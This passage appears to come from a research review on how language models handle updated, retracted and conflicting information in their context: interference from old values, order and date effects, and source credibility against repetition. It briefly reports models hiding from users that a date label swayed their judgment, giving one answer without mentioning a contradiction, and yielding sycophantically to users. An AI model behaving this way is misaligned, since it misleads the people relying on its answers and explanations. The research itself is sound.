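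The lighter tests in *When Context Changes* fit the first of these stages. With two old values, Qwen2.5-7B returned the more recent one in all 54 of its old-value errors. With eight, it returned the most recent in 44 percent of such errors, compared with 12.5 percent expected by chance. GPT-4o made only seven errors with 64 old values, and each time it returned one of the two most recent. None of the models in these tests returned the first value.

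### Telling a model to ignore earlier values

In the key-value task, the closest thing to a retraction is an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key, which Wang and Sun inserted late in the stream. It withdraws the old values without supplying a new one, although further updates follow. At 100 updates, the instruction improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse with it. The errors also changed, with models now often returning values from just before the instruction, as though it had drawn attention to them.

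Other prompt wordings did little better. Wang and Sun told models to concentrate on the updates that followed, or announced that a new session was starting. They also asked models where the answers would be. The models correctly said at the end of the stream, but recalled the answers no more accurately than before. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy in only one of four pairs of models, though the reasoning versions often ran out of output space at around 100 updates.

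A fake exchange worked better than an instruction to forget the earlier pairs. Wang and Sun interrupted the stream 120 updates before the end with a user's question about the current values, an invented reply from the assistant, and a new user message introducing the remaining pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash was then as accurate with 150 updates as it had been with 30 to 45 updates and no interruption. The exchange makes the earlier pairs look like a finished task, which apparently helps the model separate them from the new ones. Accuracy still fell as updates accumulated.

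Those instructions covered whole batches of values, whereas *When Context Changes* tested labeling a single value as outdated. In its dialogues, a user changes preferences about meals, music or learning, then mentions an old preference again shortly before the question. In one version the mention is ambiguous, and in another the user describes the old preference as an earlier choice that is no longer current. A third version replaces the mention with neutral text. The table shows the results for 600 dialogues.

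| Text shortly before the question | Qwen2.5-7B: current value | Qwen2.5-7B: old value | GPT-4o: current value | GPT-4o: old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous mention of the old value | 12.3% | 84.8% | 79.7% | 19.0% |
| Old value labelled as no longer current | 62.5% | 25.5% | 98.5% | 0% |
| Neutral text | 62.3% | 17.0% | 95.0% | 2.8% |

Some of the errors in the first row may be reasonable, because a user who mentions an old preference again might have gone back to it. The label rules out that reading, and it strongly affected both models' answers. But Qwen2.5-7B still gave an old value more often with the labelled mention than with neutral text. Moving the labelled mention closer to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old-value answers from 14.8 to 36.7 percent, while GPT-4o gave no old values in either position. So for the weaker model, a sentence that declares a value obsolete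 also works as a reminder of it, much like Shnaidman's sentence calling an option incorrect.

### Recalling the first value and the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used the same kind of stream to compare the two types of interference. Each of 46 categories received between 3 and 300 values. They used identical streams for two questions, one asking for the first value of each category, which tests retroactive interference, and the other asking for the latest, which tests proactive interference.

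With three values per category, average accuracy over 39 models was about 94 percent for both first and latest values. With 300 values per category, it was 25 percent for first values and 3 percent for latest values. Chattaraj and Raj scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. A model that was always right would score about 188. Every model scored higher on first values than on latest values, by 69.5 points on average.

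This gap has an *effect size* of d = 1.73, meaning that the average gap is 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps across models, which is about 40 points. The gap still varies considerably between models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 on first values and 170 on latest values, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 186 and 22.

The individual scores may contain errors. GPT-5 has the same first-value score as o1, 186.4, although its accuracy at 300 values was 38 percent and o1's was 100 percent. Joining the measured points with straight lines would give GPT-5 a score of at most 182. Five models from three companies also share a first-value score of exactly 162.5. Errors of this size would hardly affect an average gap of 69.5 points but could matter for models with small gaps.

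In 56 percent of the errors on latest values, the model gave an earlier value from the right category, and in another 42.5 percent it gave no value. Only 0.2 percent were invented values, which contradicts Wang and Sun's finding that invented values become common at high loads. Chattaraj and Raj may have excluded some of the worst failures by discarding sessions in which they could extract answers for fewer than half of the categories.

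More than 97 percent of all wrong retrievals showed no sign of doubt. Chattaraj and Raj used a language model to look for explicit refusals, and it found them in 8.6 percent of the cases where a model gave no latest value and in none of the cases where a model gave no first value. Cases with no latest value made up 42.5 percent of the errors on latest values, so refusals were less than 4 percent of those errors. The 97 percent appears to include answers that left a category out, which a user could notice more easily than an old value from the right category.

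### Does attention protect early entries?

Chattaraj and Raj attribute the gap to how transformers use attention. They argue that early entries gain influence at the expense of recent ones because every later token can attend to an early one. However, they measured only the models' answers, and they acknowledge that they came up with the explanation afterwards and did not examine attention. They also accept that the two tasks could expose two bottlenecks in a single process.

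Their data on wrong answers give this account mixed support. When each category had three values, models that missed the latest value showed a clear preference for early ones. The old values they gave had an average position of 0.12, where 0 is the start of the stream and 1 is the end. With more values per category, the average moved towards the middle, as it would if models chose at random among the old values. In *When Context Changes*, the wrong answers tended instead to be the more recent of the old values.

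The design also makes first values easier to find. All 46 appear together at the start of the stream, so a model could answer every first-value question correctly from that block alone. The latest values are scattered among updates to other categories.

The one-way flow of information could also make first values easier to recall, even if attention did not favour them. When a model reads "fruit: plum", it can record that no fruit came before, but it has to wait until the question arrives to work out that "fruit: quince" was the last. Nobody has tested this explanation on these streams.

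Even without any advantage for early entries, a large number of old values can outweigh the current one. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, describes the simplest case, in which n values attract equal attention and the model picks the current one with probability 1/n. That is too pessimistic, since it predicts 33 percent for three values, where the 39 models averaged 94. *When Context Changes* gives a more general formula, which for k equally attractive old values reduces to

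P(current value) = 1 / (1 + k·e^−Δ)

where Δ is the current value's advantage in attention score over each old one. Suppose the current value gets 20 times the weight of any single old value, so that Δ is about 3. The model is then right 91 percent of the time with 3 values in total, 69 percent with 10, 17 percent with 100 and 6 percent with 300. The current value's advantage never changes, but the old values together gain more and more weight.

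This formula treats attention as one step that copies a value into the answer, which real models do not do. It also does not explain why Chattaraj and Raj found that, with 200 or more values per category, accuracy on latest values in a given session tended to be either above 85 percent or below 5 percent. Something else must also affect all 46 answers at once.

Attention has been measured directly in much smaller models, and the results differ between them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention going to old values instead of the current one was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. These figures combine all the old values, so they can't show whether the earliest gets special protection. Both models still represented the current value when they answered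 incorrectly. In those cases, a simple classifier trained on the models' activations gave the current value an average probability of over 80 percent.

Training must matter as well. All 39 models are transformers, so one-way attention alone would not easily explain why the gap was 8 points in Claude 4.5 Opus and 164 in o1.

### Results on models from 2026

None of these papers reports running the 46-key test on a model released in 2026, but *When Context Changes* tested newer models on a lighter version, with up to 256 old identifiers for a single item, such as a meeting room or delivery route. At the highest load, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 2025 model GPT-5 answered all 36 questions correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly and gave an old value twice. The older GPT-4o gave an old value in at least 31 of 36 cases.

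GPT-5's perfect score contrasts with its 99 out of 188 on latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's test. The most obvious difference is that one test asks for a single value and the other for 46 at once, which also made a large difference for Llama 4 Maverick. Failure rates from 46-key streams are therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone corrects a single fact in a conversation.

*When Context Changes* also found a task that newer models often fail. Models were given logs of 2,048 operations that move items between 16 slots and had to name the current contents of a slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though the output limit cut off nine of Opus's answers. Both were correct in all 40 cases when the prompt listed the final state. Each move in these logs depends on earlier ones, so one mistake can make the final answer wrong. The low scores therefore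 show that the models had trouble working through the history, but not that old values interfered with recalling the current one.

In another set of tasks in the paper, a model has to book services or schedule sessions after reading up to 96 directives, some of which retract an earlier directive by name. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining answers were cut off, missing or in an unusable format, and no readable answer was wrong. The prompts spelled out the rules for retractions, and the results do not separate retractions from ordinary updates. Still, the results suggest that reasoning models can apply explicit retractions when the rules are clear.

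### Building forgetting into the model

Since instructions to forget had worked so poorly, Xie proposed changing the model itself. The system, called SleepGate, takes its inspiration from *memory consolidation*, the process by which sleep strengthens some memories and lets others fade. It works on the keys and values that a transformer stores for earlier tokens:

1. A tagger compares stored entries and marks those that a later entry about the same subject has replaced.
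2. A small network, the forgetting gate, gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1.
3. A consolidation module merges related entries into a summary.

In the version Xie tested, the gate's score reduces attention to an old entry without deleting it. The model adds 5·log r to the entry's attention score, where r is the gate's retention score. This multiplies the entry's weight by r⁵, so an entry with a retention score of 0.01 keeps one ten-billionth of its weight before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. This version skips the merging step, so the results are not evidence about consolidation in the strict sense.

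Xie trained a four-layer transformer with 793,000 parameters on artificial tokens. Each trial updated a single item, and the model had to give that item's latest value. Even the smallest model in Wang and Sun's test was about 750 times larger than Xie's.

| Number of values | SleepGate | Same transformer without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 2.0% |
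| 15 | 73.5% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 30.5% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 2.5% |

The first row undermines the comparison. The ordinary transformer was right just 8 percent of the time even with only one value, when there was no older value to interfere. It had barely learned to look up a value, so its failures with more values can't all come from interference. SleepGate's own results are more informative. The gate can suppress a few old values, but with 30, SleepGate returned an outdated value in 62 percent of trials. Xie lists documents with inserted correction sentences as possible training material, but the experiment did not include any.

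*When Context Changes* provides better evidence, at a larger scale, that reducing attention to old values helps. It raised attention to the current value and lowered attention to old ones while existing models answered. Accuracy rose from 42 to 89 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5 to 81 percent in Mistral-7B. Repeating the current value just before the question, which needs no access to the model's internals, raised accuracy to 65 and 98 percent, respectively. Both methods relied on a program that had already identified the current value from fixed sentence patterns, so the results show that a model can use this information but not that it can find it unaided.

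SleepGate's tagger treats a later entry about the same subject as a replacement for the earlier one. This works for key-value streams, where the latest value is always right. In the Tarrow Bridge example, the rule would treat a correction, a price rise and a stranger's contradiction alike, and it would suppress the old toll even when the question is about January.

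## Conflicting passages with no stated correction: order and date

Two passages can contradict each other without either one mentioning the other. Suppose a prompt contains an undated county leaflet that gives the toll on the Tarrow Bridge as 2 pounds, followed by an undated motoring guide that gives it as 3 pounds. A model that names only one toll may give the leaflet's figure because of how the leaflet is written, or because it comes first.

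An experimenter can separate these two influences by running both orders. Suppose the model chooses the leaflet's figure in 80 percent of trials when the leaflet comes first and in 60 percent when it comes second. The log-odds are then 1.39 and 0.41. If content and position simply add up, then

log-odds with the leaflet first = c + p

log-odds with the leaflet second = c − p

The content preference, c, is the average of the two values, 0.90 nats, and the position preference, p, is half their difference, 0.49 nats. An experimenter who ran only the first order would measure 1.39 nats and couldn't tell how much came from each preference. Reporting only the average across both orders would hide the position preference. For example, a model that always chose the first passage would pick the leaflet half the time, just like a model that chose at random.

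*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found strong content preferences in eight models of that period, including GPT-4. The researchers first asked each model questions without any documents and kept its answers and the background it gave. ChatGPT then wrote passages supporting different answers. One described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and said it had a royal palace. Models readily accepted such a passage when it was the only evidence, but when they also saw a passage supporting their original answer, they tended to keep that answer. If an experimenter always put the familiar claim first, this preference would look like an effect of order.

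The wording of a passage also matters. When Xie and colleagues changed only "Washington D.C." to "London" in a sentence that still mentioned the Washington Monument, the models mostly kept to what they had learned in training. The study's main measure is the share of original answers among all answers that chose a side, so it leaves out the third option, "uncertain", which is often the best response to a bare contradiction.

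### Which passage shapes a summary

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent work on order. Its 5,781 items cover six kinds of conflict. Three have a correct answer, and the other three call for a balanced summary. In one item, for example, the question is what Peter Cusack is known for, and the passages describe two men of that name, a musician and a rugby league player.

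To find out how much each passage contributed to a summary, they used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It works as follows:

1. A small separate model, the scorer, computes how probable the finished summary is, given every possible selection of the passages.
2. For each passage, the method measures how much adding it raises the summary's average log-probability per token.
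3. It averages these gains over all the orders in which the passages could be added.
4. Negative values become zero, and the rest are rescaled to add up to 100 percent.

With two passages, the value of the first is

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

where v is the average log-probability. Suppose v is −3.0 with no passage, −1.5 with the first, −2.5 with the second and −1.2 with both. The first passage then has a value of 1.4 and the second 0.4, so their shares are 78 and 22 percent.

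The table shows the first passage's share in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. The equal share is one divided by the average number of passages, so it is only a rough guide.

| What the passages differ in | Equal share | Llama, original order | Llama, shuffled | GPT-OSS, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which person or thing a name refers to | 34% | 69.0% | 59.0% | 55.2% |
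| Level of detail | 19% | 38.4% | 35.3% | 27.4% |
| Viewpoint | 22% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 46.5% |

Yang and colleagues report that the first passage also dominated in the other five models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They conclude that models inherently prefer early evidence and that shuffling the passages does not remove this preference.

The shuffling result is hard to interpret because they do not explain how they numbered the passages afterwards. If "Evidence 1" means whichever passage comes first after shuffling, the result is good evidence of a position effect, because shuffling breaks the link between content and position. If it means the passage that originally came first, the result suggests an effect of content instead. Their interpretation fits the first reading.

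Either way, these shares reveal little about which of two incompatible claims a model would accept. The musician and the rugby player named Peter Cusack both exist, so a summary can include more about the musician without implying that the rugby player doesn't exist.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the order effect in the models' internal activations. In both models, the activations for a prompt with all the passages were closer to those for the first passage alone than an even mixture of the activations for each passage would be. Steering Llama's activations back towards the even mixture raised its accuracy on questions with dated evidence from 19.5 to 38.7 percent. They treat this as causal evidence that the order bias lies in the internal representations. But a rival method that only strengthens the influence of the context as a whole raised accuracy to 34.7 percent, so most of the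 gain didn't require correcting for order. In GPT-OSS-20B, the rival method did slightly better than steering, with 65.5 percent compared with 64.1.

### Moving a single piece of evidence

A cleaner way to measure the effect of position is to move only one item. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using results from published biology experiments. For example, a model reads how a cancer drug affected a gene in several types of cell, then gives the probability that the drug activates that gene in another type. The researchers placed one persuasive result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and filled the other places with the same neutral results in the same order.

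They measured changes in belief in *decibans*, a unit that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good introduced for weighing evidence that arrives piece by piece:

weight in decibans = 10 · log₁₀ (odds after ÷ odds before)

Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, three roughly double them, and one multiplies them by 1.26. A nat is about 4.3 decibans. In the warehouse example, the report that multiplied the odds by 9 had a weight of 9.5 decibans, and the independent denial had a weight of −4.8.

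The table shows how much higher the stated belief was when the persuasive result came first than when it came later, averaged over the three later positions. Ibis0 is a family of models that the researchers trained from Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities. The "classifier" version outputs a number directly instead of writing it in words. The last column shows the size of each effect for a belief that would otherwise be 50 percent.

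| Model | Advantage of coming first (decibans) | 95% interval | A belief of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, without written reasoning | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, without written reasoning | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 | 49.8% |
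| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, with written reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

The effects are small and differ in direction. Four models gave the result more weight when it came first. Claude Opus 5 and the reasoning version of Ibis0 gave slightly more weight to later positions, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. For comparison, Ding's pull towards an explicitly corrected value was 2.4 to 9.8 decibans in the eight models that showed one.

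This test contains no conflict because the other nine results are neutral. In a second test, Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with an invented one of equal strength in the opposite direction and ran both orders. This is the two-passage design with evidence instead of assertions. However, they averaged the two orders to cancel any order effect, because they wanted to know whether a model's response to the pair equals the sum of its responses to each result alone. GPT-5.6 Sol came within 0.26 decibans of that sum and Claude Opus 5 within 1.55, while Qwen3 without written reasoning differed from it by 7.54. Reporting the two orders separately would show whether the first or the second of two opposing results has more influence.

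### Contradictions that go unmentioned

A model could report that the leaflet and the guide disagree instead of choosing between them. Kurfalı (2026) uses the term *conflict blindness* for when a model receives incompatible evidence and gives a single answer without revealing the conflict. Unlike a hallucination, which nothing in the context supports, a conflict-blind answer has support in the text, so a user who checks it may find a passage that confirms it and stop looking.

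*Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2025) placed three mutually exclusive statements in long documents and found that models generally failed to point out the conflict. The follow-up, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026), used two statements and news articles in five languages. One article might mention John Delcroft, the original lead vocalist of an invented band called Cinderfax, while another gives that role to John Ashwren. The researchers then asked for the vocalist's name. Each of the 12 models received 2,400 such questions at each text length, which gives the following totals.

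| Names in the answer | About 1,000 words | About 25,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85 (0.3%) | 27 (0.1%) |
| Only one | 28,460 (98.8%) | 24,395 (84.7%) |
| Neither | 255 (0.9%) | 4,378 (15.2%) |

The researchers counted any answer that gave both names as recognising the conflict. GPT-5.2 never gave both names in its 2,400 answers with the short texts, and did so in 13 answers with the long ones. Longer texts made several smaller models fail to find either name. But length can't explain why models ignored the conflict, because they also ignored it in texts of about two pages.

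Part of the result is explained by the question, which ended with an instruction to answer with only the full name and so discouraged models from mentioning a disagreement. When Östling and Kurfalı removed that instruction in a smaller set of tests, models mentioned more of the conflicts but still failed to mention a large majority. Östling and Kurfalı also set reasoning models to their lowest level of effort, so the figures may not hold for a model that reasons at length.

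Some conflicts are less clear-cut than the one about the singer. For example, some items name two people as a newspaper's editor or a company's chief executive, and both could be correct if the job had changed hands. A model would still mislead its user by naming only one.

Models are much better at finding contradictions when asked to look for them. Östling and Kurfalı cite work by Lovering and colleagues in which the best models found about 60 percent of inserted contradictions with this instruction. This suggests that models can often recognise a conflict they would not mention when answering an ordinary question.

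Yang and colleagues found signs of the same gap inside models. They took prompts with conflicting evidence, made a consistent version of each, and recorded the model's activations for both. At every layer, they trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that separates the two versions using a weighted sum of activations. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random conflicting prompt above a random consistent one (0.5 is chance). For most kinds of conflict, the AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers.

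They conclude that models have a strong internal awareness of conflicts. But they made many of the consistent versions by removing the conflicting passages, which also shortens the prompt, so the probe might partly detect length. Length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the probe did little better than chance on news articles that differ mainly in emphasis and choice of facts, even though the consistent versions of those prompts also had articles removed. Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information about the conflict, and the swapped-boxes experiments showed that a model doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can find.

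### Later in the prompt and later in time

Dates give a reader a better reason than position to prefer one passage. Consider this prompt:

> Notice of March 2025: the toll on the Tarrow Bridge is 3 pounds.
>
> Notice of June 2023: the toll on the Tarrow Bridge is 2 pounds.

A model that prefers later text would give the current toll as 2 pounds, while one that relies on the dates would give 3 pounds. If the notices appeared in chronological order, both models would give 3 pounds, and an experimenter couldn't tell them apart. The update streams in the previous section always ran in chronological order, so they can't show whether a model relies on position or date.

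Search results often arrive in no particular order, so the distinction between order and date matters in practice. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) treats outdated information as a separate type of conflict because it calls for a different response from a dispute between opinions. A person asked how many planets astronomers have discovered outside the solar system would go by the most recent article, wherever it appeared in the results.

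The most recent document is not always the right one to use, however. Yang and colleagues include a question about which university a researcher attended in 2030. One passage describes him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. The other, dated December 2038, marks his 14 years at Macquarie University. Macquarie is correct because 2030 falls within those 14 years, not because 2038 is the later date. GPT-5 answered 68.0 percent of questions like this one correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7 percent and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only 19.5 percent. The researchers don't break these scores down by passage order, so it is unclear how many errors came from misreading dates and how many from favouring the first passage.

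Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) isolated the effect of a date in *The Silent Judge*. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of explanatory answers from the forum ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench collection. They labelled one text in each pair as dating from 2025 and the other as dating from 1950, then swapped the labels without changing the texts or their order.

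| Texts and model | First text chosen when labelled 2025 | First text chosen when labelled 1950 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, GPT-4o | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Stories, GPT-4o | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

The quality and position of the texts stayed the same, so neither can explain the shifts. The researchers define their measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but they calculate it as the difference between the two percentages. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in that calculation, so more than 30 of GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers may have changed.

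Preferring the text with the newer date label can be reasonable for factual subjects, since knowledge from 1950 may be out of date. The larger shifts for explanatory answers are consistent with this. But the models were supposed to judge texts they could read in full, and an old date is no reason to rate a story lower. When explaining their choices, the models never mentioned the dates and cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead, so a user who read only the explanation would not know that the date had mattered.

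The experiment shows why swapping labels cannot replace swapping positions. Averaged over the two labellings, GPT-4o chose the first story in 69 percent of pairs and Gemini in 75 percent. Because the stories never changed places, we can't tell whether the models favoured the first position or the first stories happened to be better. The texts also did not contradict each other on a particular fact, so the shifts do not measure how much weight a model gives to a newer claim when two sources disagree. Testing that would require presenting the two toll notices in both orders and, for each order, swapping their dates.

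### Early and late advantages compared

Models favor earlier text in some experiments and later text in others. The table also includes two of the recall studies from the previous section.

| Study | Competing text | What the model does | Position with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | About 3 to 5 passages on average | Summarises them | First |
| Igoe and colleagues | One persuasive result among nine neutral ones | Gives a probability | First in four models, later in two, neither in one |
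| Chattaraj and Raj | 3 to 300 values per category | Recalls the first or the latest value | First |
| *When Context Changes* | One current value and several old ones | Recalls the current value | Among old values given by mistake, the more recent |

The differences between the tasks could explain the disagreement on their own. A summary can start with the first passage without treating it as more credible, whereas a recall question has one right answer. None of these studies gave a model the same passages with different tasks and compared the effect of order on its answers. Yang and colleagues come closest. They found that the activations of GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards early passages both in questions with a correct answer and in summaries, but they measured the passages' influence on the output only for summaries.

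Text length is another possible cause. Östling and Kurfalı varied it from about 1,000 to 25,000 words but sorted the models' choices by language, not by which statement came first. At every length, the models favored information in the other four languages over information in Russian. But language decided the choice in less than a tenth of the cases, so order could have had a large effect that their analysis does not measure.

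The evidence on model size is indirect. Yang and colleagues scored how unevenly each model drew on the passages, with 0 meaning perfectly even use. For passages about people or things with the same name, Llama's score fell from 41.5 with 8 billion parameters to 27.7 with 70 billion. Across two model families and three kinds of summary, the larger model was more even in five of six comparisons. The exception was GPT-OSS's summaries of passages with different levels of detail, where the 120-billion-parameter version scored 23.8 and the 20-billion version scored 21.8. The researchers nevertheless write that size does not reliably help, but the example they cite shows the larger model using the passages more evenly, with GPT-OSS scoring 31.9 at 120 billion parameters and 39.8 at 20 billion. The score measures unevenness whichever passage benefits, so it can't show whether order affects larger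 models less.

In recall tests, models remembered first values better than the latest ones only as updates accumulated. This result doesn't apply directly to two contradictory passages, because nobody has told the model whether to look for the first claim or the latest. None of the two-passage experiments here gradually increased the number of competing claims while keeping the question the same.

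Written reasoning is the only factor tested directly. It lowered the advantage of coming first by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and 0.45 in Ibis0. The interval for Qwen3 barely excludes zero, so the evidence comes mainly from Ibis0, where the reduction turned a small preference for the first position into a small preference for later ones. Differences in how much models reason could therefore produce opposite order effects, even in models with the same origin.

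Earlier passages may have an advantage because of the *attention sink*, the tendency of transformers to give the first tokens a large share of attention whatever they contain. In *How Does LLM Process Conflicting Information*, Coronel (2025) found that activation patching had a stronger effect when the conflicting statement came first among the premises, and suggested an attention sink as the reason. This remains a hypothesis, and it would not explain why Claude Opus 5 tends to favor later passages.

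These order effects complicate any test of corrections, because a correction normally comes after the statement it corrects. A model that prefers later text would therefore seem to follow corrections, and one that prefers earlier text would seem to resist them. An experimenter can separate the effect of order from the effect of the correction by placing some corrections first, for example "The leaflet below gives the wrong toll. The correct toll is 3 pounds," followed by a leaflet that gives the toll as 2 pounds. A model that only prefers later text would then answer 2 pounds, while one that follows the correction would answer 3.

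## Source credibility against repetition

Contradictory claims may also differ in who makes them and how often they appear. Suppose the county highways office gives the toll on the Tarrow Bridge as 3 pounds, while one social media user gives it as 2 pounds in two posts. A careful reader would probably believe the highways office, and would not count the second post as further evidence, since the same person wrote both. Language models also tend to favour the official source, but repeating the post can reverse that preference.

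Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of source authority in *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*. They wrote up false statements, such as "water itself is highly toxic", as Twitter posts, blogs, news reports and research papers. With one of these texts in the prompt, ChatGPT's accuracy on questions about the statement itself fell from over 95 percent to 33 percent. Accuracy dropped further with each step from Twitter post to research paper in all three models tested.

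A research paper differs from a tweet in wording and detail as well as authority, so this design can't show how much authority alone matters. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested research agents, models that search for documents and write reports, and varied format and authority separately. The agents adopted false claims 61 percent of the time from high-authority sources and 46 percent from low-authority ones. The gap between formats was larger, with 61 percent for papers and 37.5 percent for posts.

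### Measuring a source preference

To isolate the effect of a source's name, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put the conflicting claims in two tables that are otherwise identical. Both tables describe the same fictional person, building, product or other entity. For example, one pair describes a small business owner called Sarah Kim, but one table gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. There are 7,440 such pairs. Without source names, the models chose the altered value about as often as the original, so neither was noticeably more plausible.

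The sources are also invented, so a model's existing associations with a real newspaper don't affect the result. They include a "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers named after fictional towns, people with common American names, and usernames made of random words and digits. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter.

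The *source preference* is the change in that probability when the names appear:

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Here is an invented example, in which A is the civil registry's date and a social media user gives the other.

| Order of the tables | P(A) without sources | P(A) with sources | SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry first | 0.60 | 0.72 | +0.12 |
| Registry second | 0.44 | 0.60 | +0.16 |

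The average is +0.14, or 14 percentage points in favour of the registry. This model is also more likely to choose whichever table comes first, but it does so with and without names, so the subtraction largely removes that effect.

One weakness of the measure is that probabilities near 0 or 1 have little room to move. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a probability of 50 percent to 60 percent, but it raises a probability of 90 percent only to 93 percent. A model with a strong position preference will therefore tend to show a small source preference, even if the names affect its odds as much as they do in other models. Schuster and colleagues found weaker source preferences in models with stronger position preferences, and they consider their estimates conservative for this reason.

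### Which sources models prefer

All 13 models favoured a claim with any kind of source over one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, the models overall ranked government first, newspapers second, and individual people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Each model's order was also consistent, so a model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to people also preferred government to people.

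Models also favoured popular sources, such as newspapers with a high circulation and users with many followers. To check that they weren't just responding to a large number, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles, gender and age had only weak effects.

A model's stated view of which source is more credible does not reliably predict its choices. In 38 of 195 comparisons across sources and models, the stated preference was the opposite of the measured one. The ranking of sources also does not depend on forcing a choice. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", 11 of the 13 models ranked the sources in the same order as before. Most models seldom used the new option, even though the tables did not determine the answer.

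A claim's source also affects newer closed models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions the models had already answered correctly. The researchers added a claim supporting a wrong option and varied who made it. The models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user, and they adopted a source's answer more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's.

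Other tests found less consistent responses. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model adopted the wrong answer 1.3 percent of the time from a source described as 20 percent reliable and 58.6 percent of the time from one described as 90 percent reliable. For a Claude model, the figures were 2.6 and 20.3 percent. The stated reliability made almost no difference to a GPT and a Qwen model. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that a more authoritative source moved all four models tested towards clearly false claims but further away from claims worded in absolute terms.

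A model that resists false claims can also resist true ones. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, half of the claims supported the right answer to a question the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27 percent of suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. A low rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that a model is good at judging sources.

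### Repetition and majority

Two posts that agree could influence a model because two people support the claim or because its words appear twice. To separate these explanations, Schuster and colleagues pitted a government source against social media users, the most and least preferred source types, in three conditions. They measured how far each condition shifted the source preference relative to a prompt with one table from each side.

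| Support for the social media value | Number of users | Average shift | Smallest change in odds that could produce the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate tables from two users | 2 | 33.9 points | × 4.1 |
| One table that names two users | 2 | 6.2 points | × 1.3 |
| The same table twice from one user | 1 | 30.0 points | × 3.4 |

Repeating a single user's table adds no information, so a reader using Bayes' rule would keep the same belief. Yet the shift was almost as large as with two users in separate tables, and in both cases all 13 models went from favouring the government's value to favouring the social media value. When one table named both users, the models still favoured the government's value. The shift depended mostly on how many times the table appeared, and much less on how many users supported the value.

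The last column of the table follows from a limit on how far a change in odds can move a probability. If the odds change by a factor f, the probability can move by at most

(√f − 1) / (√f + 1)

Doubling the odds raises a probability by at most 17 points, from about 41 to about 59 percent. A 30-point shift requires multiplying the odds by at least 3.4. The repeated table therefore had at least as much effect as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.4 would have on a Bayesian reader.

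This also rules out the simplest attention-based explanation. If each copy attracted the same attention and the model chose in proportion to attention, a second copy would only double the odds. Something else must add to the effect, but Schuster and colleagues measured only the models' answers, not their internal workings.

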